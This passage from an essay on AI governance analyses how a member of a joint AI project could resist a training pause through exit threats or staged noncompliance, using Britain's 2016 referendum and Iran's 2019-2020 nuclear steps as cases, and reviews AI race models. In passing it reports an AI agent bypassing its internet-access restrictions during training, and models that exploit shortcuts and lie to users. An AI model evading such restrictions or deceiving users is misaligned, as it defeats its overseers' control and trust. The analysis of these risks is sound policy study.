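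These modest concessions don't prove that the other governments thought Britain would stay. They may have taken the risk of an exit seriously but valued free movement more than British membership. They may also have doubted that a better offer would change many votes. Under the two conditions for an informal veto, the threat could have been credible without being fully effective.

Cameron campaigned to remain, but on 23 June 2016 about 52 per cent of voters chose to leave. He announced his resignation the next morning. The concessions lapsed because EU leaders had made them conditional on a vote to stay. Britain left in January 2020. Wilson had taken the same risk with a referendum in 1975 and won by about two to one.

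In Fearon's lock-in, by contrast, the leader carries out the threat to avoid the consequences of backing down. Cameron wanted to back down and asked the public to let him, but he no longer controlled the decision. A government that promised a referendum if an AI pause exceeded six months would gain the same kind of leverage and take the same risk. The pause might end before the vote, and the public might still choose to leave.

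### What would make an AI exit threat believable

Preparations to leave can be more convincing than speeches, especially when they make leaving more valuable. Suppose again that leaving is worth $30 billion to D and staying through the pause is worth $40 billion. D then spends $5 billion on chips and a data centre, which raises the value of leaving to $45 billion. It cannot recover the $5 billion by staying, so the cost no longer affects its choice, and it would now prefer to leave if the others paused. This makes its threat credible regardless of public opinion.

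The purchase would be weaker evidence if D could resell the chips or use them equally well inside the project. A completed site with its own power supply and a team ready to run it would be stronger evidence. If a government without a large data centre first mentioned leaving in the week of the vote, the others could reasonably doubt that it would be training frontier models before a twelve-month pause ended.

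Recalling staff is quicker and cheaper, which makes it a less convincing sign that a member would leave. It would hurt the project immediately, and the member would lose whatever its researchers would have learned by staying. But the government could send them back after the vote. Giving them long contracts at a national laboratory would be better evidence that the government expected them to remain at home.

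Legislation makes a threat to leave more believable if it limits ministers' choices. A law that ends membership automatically once a pause has lasted 90 days does this, because ministers would need another vote in parliament to stop it. Ministers who are merely allowed to withdraw are as free to stay as they were before. Money already voted for a national programme would also make the threat somewhat more believable. Even a formal notice of withdrawal doesn't prove that a member will leave, as the postal dispute showed.

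A government's earlier choices at home may help the other members judge what it will do. Research by the political scientist Roseanne McManus suggests that leaders' domestic decisions can shape their international reputations, perhaps as much as their past foreign policy does. The effect depends partly on whether the domestic decision and the later one involve similar costs. For example, a government that has already accepted higher electricity prices to supply national data centres has shown that it will bear one of the costs of leaving and running its own programme.

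Advanced AI might also make a bad reputation less of a deterrent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how governments could reassure rivals about their use of AI, considers a state whose systems could give it a decisive advantage over all others. Such a state might care much less about how other countries treated it afterwards, although breaking its word would probably still do it some harm. If a member thought it was a few months from that position, past withdrawals in ordinary circumstances would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

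Too much preparation to leave could weaken a member's threat. If a member has built its data centres, hired its team and passed its withdrawal law, the others may conclude that it will leave whatever they decide, and they would then have no reason to give up the pause. To keep its leverage, the member has to look ready to leave but still willing to stay. It could show that willingness, for example, by paying its contributions on time and naming the exact change that would satisfy it.

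The United States would need few of these preparations, because it already has the computers and probably the contractor. For the Netherlands or Canada, a signed offer from another programme might convince other members more than a national building project would, because it would show that the country could join another programme before the pause ended.

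## Partial noncompliance as pressure: Iran's steps of 2019–2020

A member that opposes a pause can put pressure on the others without leaving. In graduated noncompliance, it breaks some of its commitments in announced, reversible steps and offers to resume them if the others give way. Iran did this between May 2019 and January 2020, giving up the main limits in its nuclear agreement one after another while international inspectors measured the results.

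Graduated noncompliance differs from withdrawal because the member keeps its seat and its benefits. It also differs from secret cheating, which puts no pressure on anyone because a government can't bargain with a breach it denies. A lawful opt-out is an exemption that the rules or the other members allow, such as the one from further political integration that EU leaders offered Britain in 2016. Graduated noncompliance can be hard to distinguish from a lawful opt-out, because a government that breaks a commitment will often claim that the rules permitted it. Iran made that claim, and the European governments rejected it.

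A government may prefer this method to an exit threat because a small step does it little harm, so the others have less reason to doubt that it will act. If a member says it will pay its next contribution two months late, it probably will. The others will also find it hard to justify a heavy penalty for a small breach, and the member keeps its vote and its access to the project's models in the meantime. If its leader later drops the campaign, the leader is likely to lose less support at home than after backing down from a public promise to leave. However, a small breach gives the others little reason to change their minds, so most of the pressure comes from the further steps they expect.

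### The deal and the American withdrawal

Iran agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States on 14 July 2015 (The Iran Primer, *The Final Deal*, 2015). It accepted limits on its civilian nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Most of the limits concerned enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 from about 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to a few per cent for power stations, or to about 90 per cent for a bomb.

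Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. For 15 years it would enrich only at Natanz, where the main plant could run 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored these limits.

On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the nuclear deal. It then restored its sanctions, which also deterred European companies and banks from dealing with Iran. A year later Washington cancelled a set of sanctions waivers, and European purchases of Iranian oil ended, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*. Iran was still keeping to the deal's limits but had lost much of what it had received in return.

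Iran's Supreme National Security Council announced the first step exactly one year after Trump's announcement, in *SNSC in a Statement Addressing Nuclear Deal Parties* (2019). Iran would stop observing the limits on its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water, a liquid used in some reactors that can produce plutonium. It gave the remaining parties 60 days to restore its banking links and oil sales. If they failed, Iran would drop the limits on enrichment and stop modernising its reactor at Arak, and further steps would follow. If they succeeded, it would resume the commitments it had suspended. The Iran Primer reported that President Hassan Rouhani compared the decision to surgery meant to save the deal.

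### The five steps

Iran took each later step 60 or 61 days after the one before.

| Date of step | What Iran gave up | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2019 | Limits on stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water | Uranium over the limit on 1 July, heavy water on 17 November |
| 7 July 2019 | The 3.67% limit on enrichment | Enrichment above 3.67% on 8 July |
| 5 September 2019 | Limits on centrifuge research | 56 advanced centrifuges installed or going in on 7 September |
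| 5 November 2019 | The ban on enrichment at Fordow | Enrichment under way from 9 November |
| 5 January 2020 | The limit on the number of centrifuges | No related change by early March |

The first breach was small. The limit of 300 kilograms of gas corresponds to 202.8 kilograms of uranium, and Iran had 205.0 kilograms on 1 July, according to the IAEA's *July 2019 Board Report* (2019). The Arms Control Association judged in *Iran Threatens to Breach Nuclear Deal* that the first steps posed no immediate risk of a bomb, partly because Iran was far from completing a reactor that could use the heavy water.

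The second step was also modest. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019) records that Iran told inspectors it was enriching uranium to about 4.5 per cent. That is still within the range for power-station fuel.

For the third step, Rouhani said on 5 September that Iran would drop all the deal's limits on research and development by the following day. The IAEA's *September 2019 Board Report* (2019) lists the centrifuges that inspectors found at the Natanz pilot plant on 7 September, mostly IR-4s and IR-6s. Iran was also preparing to rebuild research lines 4 and 5 to hold 164 advanced centrifuges each. It changed the pipework on other lines so that it could collect the uranium they enriched. By 25 September those lines were accumulating enriched uranium or were ready to, according to DW's *Iran expands uranium enrichment in new breach of nuke deal* (2019).

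The IAEA (2019) reported that, for its fourth step, Iran wrote to the agency on 5 November asking for inspectors to be at Fordow the next day. The inspectors watched staff connect a cylinder of uranium gas brought from Natanz. Enrichment began three days later in two cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges. By 22 January 2020, Iran was using six cascades with a total of 1,044 centrifuges.

In its fifth step, Iran removed what *I.R. of Iran's Fifth Step Statement on JCPOA Commitments Reduction* (Iranian government, 2020) called the last operational limit on its nuclear programme. From then on, the programme would follow only its technical needs. Iran again offered to return to its commitments if it got relief from sanctions.

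### What Iran left in place

Iran continued to allow inspections throughout these eight months. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020), inspectors could still visit Natanz and Fordow daily if they asked. Electronic monitors still measured the level of enrichment, and Iran still applied the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Iran had not gone back to the original design of the Arak reactor or begun to separate plutonium from spent fuel. Although it had renounced the limit on the number of centrifuges, it still ran no more than 5,060 at the main Natanz plant.

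The method worked because inspections let the other governments see how far Iran had gone and be fairly sure that it had not gone much further. But Iran was not fully open. It was making centrifuge parts from carbon fibre that the agency did not monitor, and inspectors had found particles of processed natural uranium at a place Iran had never declared. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank opposed to the deal, listed the carbon fibre among at least 13 breaches (FDD 2019).

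The effects of a small step can also grow without any further announcement. At the end of August 2019, The Iran Primer considered the breaches reversible and too small to make much difference to the breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb. Iran would first have had to quadruple its stock of low-enriched uranium. By 19 February 2020 it had 1,020.9 kilograms, about five times the July figure, although 268.5 kilograms was enriched only to 2 per cent. It had added almost two-thirds of the total since the previous quarterly report. A government that judged each step only on the day Iran took it would have underestimated the result.

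### What the steps obtained

Iran had asked for oil sales and banking links. Europe's main response was INSTEX, a state-owned company that was supposed to let firms trade with Iran without sending money across the border. If a German firm sold medicine to Iran and a French firm bought Iranian pistachios, INSTEX would arrange for the French buyer to pay the German seller, while a partner company in Tehran did the same for the Iranian firms. This required trade in both directions, but once Europe stopped buying oil, it sold Iran far more than it bought, and the governments never found enough euros to cover the difference.

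Iran's steps may have helped INSTEX grow, though Britain, France and Germany had already founded it in January 2019, four months before the first step. Later in 2019, more European governments became shareholders, put in money and paid for its first professional team. In March 2020 INSTEX completed its only transaction, a sale of blood-treatment medicine worth about €500,000, but the pandemic had also increased the political pressure to help Iran. On 9 March 2023, the shareholders voted to close it.

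Iran and the European governments blamed each other for INSTEX's failure. According to the UK government's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023), Iran blocked every later proposal for political reasons. An Iranian spokesman replied that the Europeans had failed to run INSTEX effectively, the Financial Tribune reported. Bourse & Bazaar mostly blames European governments for investing so little, though its author had co-written an early paper proposing such a company and may have judged them harshly for that reason. A sale worth half a million euros was far too small to replace Iran's lost oil revenue.

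Iran also gained some diplomatic attention. France, with British and German support, tried to get Tehran and Washington to negotiate, but the effort had produced no settlement by January 2020. Russia and China were more sympathetic, though their sympathy didn't restore the oil sales either. The Iran Primer (2020) collects statements in which both governments traced the crisis to the American withdrawal and Russia described Iran's steps as reversible.

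### From the dispute procedure to the strikes

Britain, France and Germany referred Iran to the deal's dispute procedure on 14 January 2020, nine days after the fifth step. They had warned Iran in November and December. In the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2020), they denied that Iran had any legal ground for reducing its compliance. Iran had cited two paragraphs of the deal, but the ministers replied that Iran had never triggered the dispute procedure itself.

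The procedure would take roughly a month and could end at the UN Security Council with earlier sanctions returning, according to JURIST's *France, Germany, UK trigger dispute mechanism under Iran nuclear deal* (2020). The Europeans were in no hurry to reach that point. Ten days after the three countries triggered the procedure, the EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, extended the timetable because the issues were complex (*Statement by High Representative Josep Borrell following consultations with JCPOA participants*, 2020).

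The fifth step therefore led to a formal complaint against Iran before the step had changed anything inspectors could see. The ministers were also responding to Iran's earlier breaches, but a milder announcement in January might have delayed the complaint.

Iran went much further in 2021. On 15 February it told the IAEA that it would stop applying the transparency measures it had kept until then. The IAEA (2021) reported that its head had warned that the agency might be unable to recover the lost knowledge later. By the spring Iran was enriching to 20 per cent. After suspected sabotage of its centrifuges in April, it announced that it would go to 60 per cent, and inspectors confirmed on 17 April that it had begun, according to the IAEA (2021). In the UK government's *Iran to start uranium enrichment up to 60%* (2021), the three European governments said that Iran had no credible civilian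 need for enrichment to that level.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom cited the 2020 dispute to justify keeping sanctions that they were due to lift in October 2023. They also said, in an explanation quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie, that Iran had twice refused opportunities to return to the deal.

In June 2025 Israel, joined by the United States, attacked Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day conflict. Britain, France and Germany later triggered snapback, the mechanism for restoring UN sanctions. The German Federal Foreign Office said the sanctions would return within 30 days unless negotiations succeeded, and they took effect again that September.

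A second war began on 28 February 2026. The heaviest fighting had wound down by April, but The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* described the two sides as still deadlocked in mid-November. Inspectors could not say where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium was or what condition it was in. According to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, they had visited the Bushehr power station in September but none of the other main sites. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council the same month.

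The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, was by then asking Iran to restore inspections gradually. A deputy foreign minister replied that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war ended for good and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

Iran's later decisions to restrict inspections and enrich to 60 per cent look like more important causes of the strikes than the five steps. The strikes came more than five years after the steps, and in January 2020 Iran's enrichment had reached only 4.5 per cent. The steps did make the later decisions easier, because they left Iran with fewer limits to break and more advanced machines to use.

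### Failed leverage or useful capability

Iran described the steps as leverage. Each came with a demand and an offer to return to compliance, and Foreign Minister Javad Zarif insisted in January 2020 that all five were reversible. The technical choices fit this account fairly well. Iran began by exceeding a stock limit by 2.2 kilograms and invited inspectors to watch, which a government rushing to build a bomb would be unlikely to do. In The Iran Primer, Kelsey Davenport and Julia Masterson of the Arms Control Association described the early steps as a slow and transparent reduction of the 12-month breakout time that kept open a return to the deal.

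If the steps were leverage, they failed largely because Iran was pressuring governments that could not give it what it wanted. The Europeans could create a trading company, but they could not lift American sanctions or make private banks ignore them. Iran may have hoped the Europeans would press Washington to change course, and they did try to arrange talks, without success.

The other reading is that Iran wanted the capability for its own sake and used the American withdrawal as an excuse to build it. The strongest evidence for this is its centrifuge research. In September 2019, as part of the third step, Iran started preparing research line 4 for IR-4 centrifuges, and by February 2020 line 6 held 72 IR-6 centrifuges. In 2021 it made its first 60 per cent enriched uranium using IR-4s in line 4 and IR-6s in line 6. If Iran had wanted only a bargaining chip, more low-enriched uranium would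 have worked almost as well and been easier to give up.

That evidence doesn't settle what Iran intended in 2019. Iran might have begun the research as leverage and used the machines when no offer came. Rouhani connected the two purposes in April 2021, when he said, addressing Israel, that the IR-6 centrifuges and the 60 per cent enrichment meant Iran was not entering talks empty-handed (RFE/RL, 2021). Iran's response to an offer of the oil sales and banking links it had asked for would be better evidence. The Europeans say that Iran turned down two chances to return to the deal, but by then it had a new government and a larger programme, so its refusals are weak evidence of its aims in 2019.

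For the governments under pressure, the intention behind a step matters less than it may seem, because a step taken as leverage can still improve the outside option of the government that takes it, as D's data centre did in the invented example. It keeps doing so for as long as the others refuse.

### A ladder for an AI pause

A dissenting member of a joint AI project could follow the same method. It might first withdraw its money and staff, then take back its computers, shut out inspectors and finally train large models of its own. No government has done this, so the sequence below is a projection based on the Iranian case and the resources that members of such a project would hold.

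| Step | How the member could undo it | What it would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Pays its contributions late | Pay the arrears with interest | Nothing except the delay |
| Recalls its staff | Send them back | What they taught colleagues at home |
| Reserves data centres on its soil for national use | Return the machines | Experimental results and experience of running large systems |
| Refuses inspections | Let inspectors return | Whatever it did while nobody was watching |
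| Trains models near the agreed limit | Delete the models | Training methods, data and possibly hidden copies |

Paying contributions late is the closest equivalent to Iran's extra 2.2 kilograms. It is easy to reverse, and the member learns nothing from it. But, like a boycott, it could prolong the pause if the money pays for the safety tests that must succeed before training resumes. So could recalling the staff who run those tests. A member would do better to withhold money for new data centres. The other members also want that money, but withholding it would not affect the length of the pause.

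Recalled researchers can return within days, but they will have spent their time away with people at home who may know much less than they do. If they spend three months showing a national laboratory's staff how to run large training jobs, the staff will still know how after the researchers leave. The project might reasonably object more to where they worked than to their absence.

Reserving national computers would be the first step to help a defecting programme directly. A host government might declare a fifth of the processors on its soil reserved for national use, then raise the share every month. The project might not need them much during a training pause, so the step would look harmless. But the other founders might respond with Forethought's kill switches, so a small reservation could lead to a serious confrontation quite early.

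The other steps work by letting the majority see what the member is doing, whereas refusing inspections leaves the majority to guess. Refusal also can't be fully reversed, because inspectors who return to a data centre can't observe the weeks they missed, and the operator could have altered the logs. Iran's uranium still exists somewhere, and inspectors may one day weigh it, but a finished training run may leave nothing behind except a file that fits on a few drives. A member that wanted its steps to remain reversible would therefore allow inspections for as long as possible, as Iran did in 2019.

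A member could start with a training run of 9 × 10^26 operations. This is just below Forethought's limit of 10^27, so it would be lawful unless the pause also lowered the limit. The member could then exceed the limit by a fifth, about the same proportion by which Iran exceeded its enrichment limit in July 2019. Few members could train at this scale. At the speed per processor assumed for Jupiter, the German supercomputer, a run of 9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 290,000 processors, 12 times as many as Jupiter has. The United States could do this, but Canada would probably be limited to late payments and recalling staff.

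In both cases, the weak point is the claim that the steps are reversible. Iran could ship uranium abroad or dilute it, and it did export 2.5 tonnes of heavy water during the winter of 2019–2020. It could also dismantle its new centrifuges, but its engineers would remember how they had performed. The European ministers called the consequences of Iran's breaches "non-reversible" as early as January 2020. In an AI project, more of what a member gained would be knowledge. Late payment is the only one of the five steps in the table that would not make the member better prepared to leave.

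### Where the Iranian case differs

Iran took its steps after the United States had left the deal and restored its sanctions, so Russia and China could excuse Iran. An AI project member outvoted on a pause would have lost under rules it had accepted, and would find such sympathy harder to win unless it could argue that the pause itself broke the treaty, for example by lasting longer than the members had agreed.

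In another respect the dissenting member would be better placed than Iran. The governments it was pressing could meet its demand themselves by voting to shorten or end the pause, without having to persuade a hostile outside power or private banks. Steps like those that won Iran a single shipment of medicine might therefore achieve more in an AI project, even if each did less harm.

A member that hoped to change the decision would also have to move faster than Iran did. Iran spread its five steps over 242 days, which would use up two-thirds of a twelve-month pause. The member might have to take a step every two or three weeks. The other governments would then have less time to check each step and agree on a reply, and they might react to the step they feared next rather than the one just taken.

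The other members of an AI project would also have more ways to retaliate than the Europeans had. By May 2019 Iran had lost most of the economic benefits of its deal, so the Europeans had little left to take away except UN sanctions relief, which they hesitated for years to withdraw. A dissenting member would still receive profits, research and access to the project's models. The others could reduce these in steps of their own and restore them when the member paid its arrears or reopened its data centres.

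## Whether a national programme outside would be more dangerous

If a dissenting member left the joint project to keep training models, the remaining members would have to judge how much danger it had added. The worry about exit threats assumes that it would add enough to make pausing worse than not pausing. The remaining members would therefore need to compare a pause during which the national programme keeps training with no pause, where the joint project keeps training. The assumption may seem obvious when a hurried national programme is compared with a joint project that has stopped training, but the members cannot choose between those two.

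### Two comparisons

A defecting member's programme will almost always look more dangerous than the paused joint project, because a paused project isn't training anything. Comparing the two is a mistake because it shows only that the other members would prefer the dissenting member to stay and pause, which they knew before it made any threat.

Once the majority believes the threat, it must choose between pausing while the defecting member runs its own programme and not pausing at all. In the invented example, the chance of catastrophe is 7 per cent with the pause and 6 per cent without it. A minister who instead compared the risk from D's programme with the risk from the paused project would give in to almost any member that could train its own model, even if pausing would still be much safer than continuing after that member left.

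### Where the 7 per cent comes from

The 7 per cent figure includes the 2 per cent risk that would remain if all four countries paused. The other 5 percentage points come from D's continued work. During the pause, D has a 50 per cent chance of reaching the dangerous capability whose warning signs led the others to stop. If it does, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent.

2% + (50% × 10%) = 7%

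If D's chance of succeeding is *p*, the risk of pausing without D is 2% + (*p* × 10%). This is lower than the 6 per cent risk of continuing when *p* is below 40 per cent. At 30 per cent, for instance, the total risk is 5 per cent, and A, B and C should pause. D's informal veto therefore depends on the difference between a 40 and a 50 per cent chance, and no intelligence agency could estimate the progress of a new AI programme that precisely.

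The break-even point moves with the danger of the programme:

| Chance of catastrophe if D reaches the capability | Pausing beats continuing if D's chance of reaching it is below |
|---|---|
| 4% | 100% |
| 5% | 80% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% |

In the top row, continuing adds four percentage points to the 2 per cent baseline. If the joint project is certain to reach the same capability within the year, those four points are the chance that it causes a catastrophe when it does. A defecting programme that was just as careful could then never make pausing worse than continuing, however fast it was. For the third premise to hold, D must be more dangerous than the joint project would have been and fairly likely to reach that capability.

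These sums add the two chances, which slightly overstates the total. If the dangers are independent, the total is 6.9 per cent and the break-even is just under 41 per cent. More importantly, the sums keep the baseline at 2 per cent, although A, B and C might behave differently with a rival outside. They also assume that the project never resumes during the year, however close D comes. Because they stop when the pause ends, they leave out the safety research that a pause makes possible, which favours pausing, and the competition from D afterwards, which favours keeping it inside.

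### How careful a defecting programme would be

A departing government would probably have few people who knew how to make a frontier model safe. It could recall only some of its citizens, and it would be tempted to put them to work on catching up. Its small team would also face safety problems that much larger teams had not solved. In 2025 Scher and colleagues noted that leading models still exploited unintended shortcuts in their tasks and lied to users despite their developers' best efforts.

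A national programme would also face less outside scrutiny. Inside the joint project, other governments could ask to see an alarming test result, and under Forethought's plan their leaders would have access to a kill switch. A national programme would answer to one government, which had just rejected a halt that its partners thought necessary. That rejection is some evidence of how the government would treat the next warning, but it isn't conclusive, because the government may have read the tests correctly. If so, the capability is less dangerous than the majority believes, and both the 10 per cent and the 6 per cent figures are too high.

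D would also have a reason to hurry, since much of its gain from leaving would depend on using the twelve months of the pause. Forethought's list of threats for American allies includes one "to cut corners and race faster". A member that made this threat to oppose a pause would benefit from looking careless, because the others would have more reason to give way if they expected its programme outside to be dangerous.

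Researchers often assume this lack of care in their models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower, and assumes that the follower accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's rate, a figure that no measurement supports.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han looked for such behaviour in the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played companies racing in pairs. In each round a player could choose safe development and advance one step, or unsafe development and advance one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose all their earnings. The race lasted at least five rounds, and the player ahead at the end won a prize.

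The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Players were no more careful when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The result about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, a player who was further ahead was less likely to turn to unsafe development. This estimate was narrowly significant at the usual threshold in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). After a round in which the player had chosen unsafely and the opponent safely, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with a larger lead making an unsafe choice more likely.

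The game also differs from an AI race because a player's setback harmed only that player, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm countries that did not cause it. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents an earlier mathematical model of a similar race in which the harm also fell only on the player who took the risk, and reports that spreading the damage did not change the results. Real governments might still take more care when their own population was at risk, or less when most of the victims would be foreign.

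In practice, leading developers have also faced pressure to cut corners. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that several safety researchers, including members of a team at OpenAI, resigned from leading laboratories in 2024 because they thought release dates were taking precedence over safety. OpenAI and Anthropic, which halted some of their work in 2026, were also among the leaders, which fits the idea that a lead makes it easier to stop. But OpenAI ordered its broadest halt after one of its agents had bypassed the restrictions on its internet access, so being near the front had not made its training safe. It seems reasonable to expect less care from a defecting programme than from the joint project, but this evidence can't show whether the difference is as large as that between 10 and 4 per cent.

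### Danger before release

The incident at OpenAI happened during training, before the company could have released the model. A defecting programme could likewise cause harm before it put a product on the market, though the other members might hope otherwise.

Some theoretical work makes a similar assumption. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing AI firms. In the version with hidden capabilities, a firm's progress inside the laboratory creates risk only after a delay, when the firm deploys it. Gan instead attributes half the danger to having a capable model in use and half to training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. This equal split is also an assumption, but the episode at OpenAI suggests that training carries some danger.

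An agent that slips past an internet filter is far from a catastrophe, and OpenAI noticed and stopped the run. A national programme with fewer people watching might take longer to notice. An accident in D's data centres could affect the other members even if they refused to buy anything D made. They should therefore estimate D's chance of training a dangerous model, which is higher than its chance of releasing one.

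### How far it would get in a year

The main argument for letting a member leave is that its national programme would be behind the joint project. Few members could quickly assemble enough chips for frontier training, and most would need time to catch up.

Estimates for the United States and China give an idea of how long catching up takes. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, but that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

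A year may seem too long for a rival only six months behind. Gan explains the difference by copying. Suppose the follower's own research advances by an amount *a* each month, and copying closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap *G*. After the leader halts, the follower catches up in

ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ months.

A follower can copy quickly while it is far behind, but copying slows as the gap closes, so it relies increasingly on its own research. For a follower that starts six months behind to catch up in 12 months, copying must supply about four-fifths of its progress at the start.

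In Gan's main calculation, the follower's own research runs at only about 13 per cent of the leader's full pace when both have the same capability. The follower would pass a halted leader after 12 months and then progress slowly on its own. Even a leader that waited for 36 months would finish first after restarting. The follower would do much better with more computing power. If it had as much as the leader and was six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

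A departing member might be less than six months behind the project, since it would take home some of the project's methods. But its progress could then slow, because a paused project would produce little new to copy. If the dangerous capability lay well beyond the point where the project had stopped, the member would have to do most of the remaining research itself.

Gan's model also allows a comparison close to the one A, B and C have to make. The chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race, 29 per cent if the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research while the follower races, and 27 per cent if both pause. The follower's refusal to pause therefore adds two percentage points to the risk, whereas giving up the pause altogether adds more than 50. These figures are for a scenario in which a full-speed race to superhuman AI is extremely dangerous, and their size is little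 guide to the real world. Still, in that scenario the leader should clearly pause even if the follower does not.

The result depends partly on when the pause comes. At the start of Gan's scenario, the follower has not yet reached the level at which its systems become dangerous, and it needs the whole 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. The result also depends heavily on the safety research, since a year of it cuts the danger at every later level to about 36 per cent of what it would have been.

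More questionably, Gan assumes that the first country to finish the race ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI for defence. If each country instead remains dangerous until it finishes its own development, even a two-year pause by both leaves the risk at 79 per cent, compared with 7 per cent under Gan's assumption.

A badly timed slowdown can increase the danger. When Gan limits the leader's risk each month, or requires it to use older models for research, the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe falls but the global chance rises. Both rules slow the leader most when its systems are already very capable, so the follower can catch up at a dangerous stage. A joint project that stopped only after serious warning signs might be in a similar position.

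The other members could at least see much of what a defecting programme was doing. Scher and colleagues point out that frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which governments can trace through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A, a proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China. Plan A estimates that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and judges that a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with open ones. This is less reassuring during a pause, because the open projects would have stopped. But a member that had left publicly would be easier to watch than a secret project, and its former partners could refuse to sell it chips.

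The chance of reaching the dangerous capability within a year therefore varies greatly between members. For Canada it is probably well below 40 per cent, so the others could pause without it. For the United States it could be close to 100 per cent if the country kept the weights and could run its machines. Pausing without the Americans would then reduce the risk only if their programme was less dangerous than the joint project would have been. The two might be about equally dangerous, since the same contractor's engineers could be running the American programme. In that case the others would gain or lose little by pausing. The most effective threat would come from a member with enough computers to reach the capability but too few skilled people to do it carefully.

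### The race model and the number of competitors

So far, D's departure has added danger only through D's own programme. The departure might also make everyone else less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how this happens.

In this model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose 0.7 for safety, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working as intended and a 30 per cent chance of causing disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them, so at *e* = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

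Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all teams choose the same safety level *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε improves its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and when it would have won anyway, the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that formula gives more than 1, teams choose *s* = 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting safety.

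Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *e* = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |

In the table, the danger grows from left to right in every row, and knowing more never makes the teams safer. Both patterns have exceptions outside it. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than cutting corners, extra teams can reduce the risk, because a weak team is then less likely to win. With μ = 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. When enmity and the importance of capability are both low, it can also be safer for teams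 to know everyone's capability than only their own.

If the joint project already had one serious rival, D's exit would mean that the column for three teams applied instead of the column for two. This supports the third premise less strongly than it seems to, because the model contains no pause. Teams choose their level of safety once, and all of them are trying to win. A project that has stopped training to examine an alarming result isn't cutting its safety to beat D. The model applies better to the period after the pause, when D might still be competing, or to a project that gave up its pause to stay ahead.

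*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the teams also start as equals, each with the same chance of winning when averaged over all possible capabilities. A country with a tenth of the project's chips would have a smaller chance than the project. This matters because, in the version of the model with full knowledge, the leading team's safety depends on how far ahead it is. With *e* = 1, a leader that is ahead by 1 or more takes full precautions. One that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. A defecting programme would therefore hardly affect the project's behaviour if it were weak, but could make the project reckless if it were close behind.

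Later models mostly agree that more competitors raise the risk. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan studies laboratories that compete for a commercial prize. Each considers only its own share of the damage from a catastrophe. That share shrinks as competitors are added, so each laboratory races harder. If every added laboratory also brings a fixed danger, each may slow down a little, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. When one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow only partly, so its restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

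Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic about a rival that is behind. In their model, the risk depends only on how far the most advanced firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, so a follower adds no danger until it catches up. When the danger is great enough, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until safety research or its rival reaches it. The follower keeps racing. If it catches up and the two firms are not too far beyond the safe level, both pause. By this model, D in the example would cause no harm for most of the year and might then stop voluntarily.

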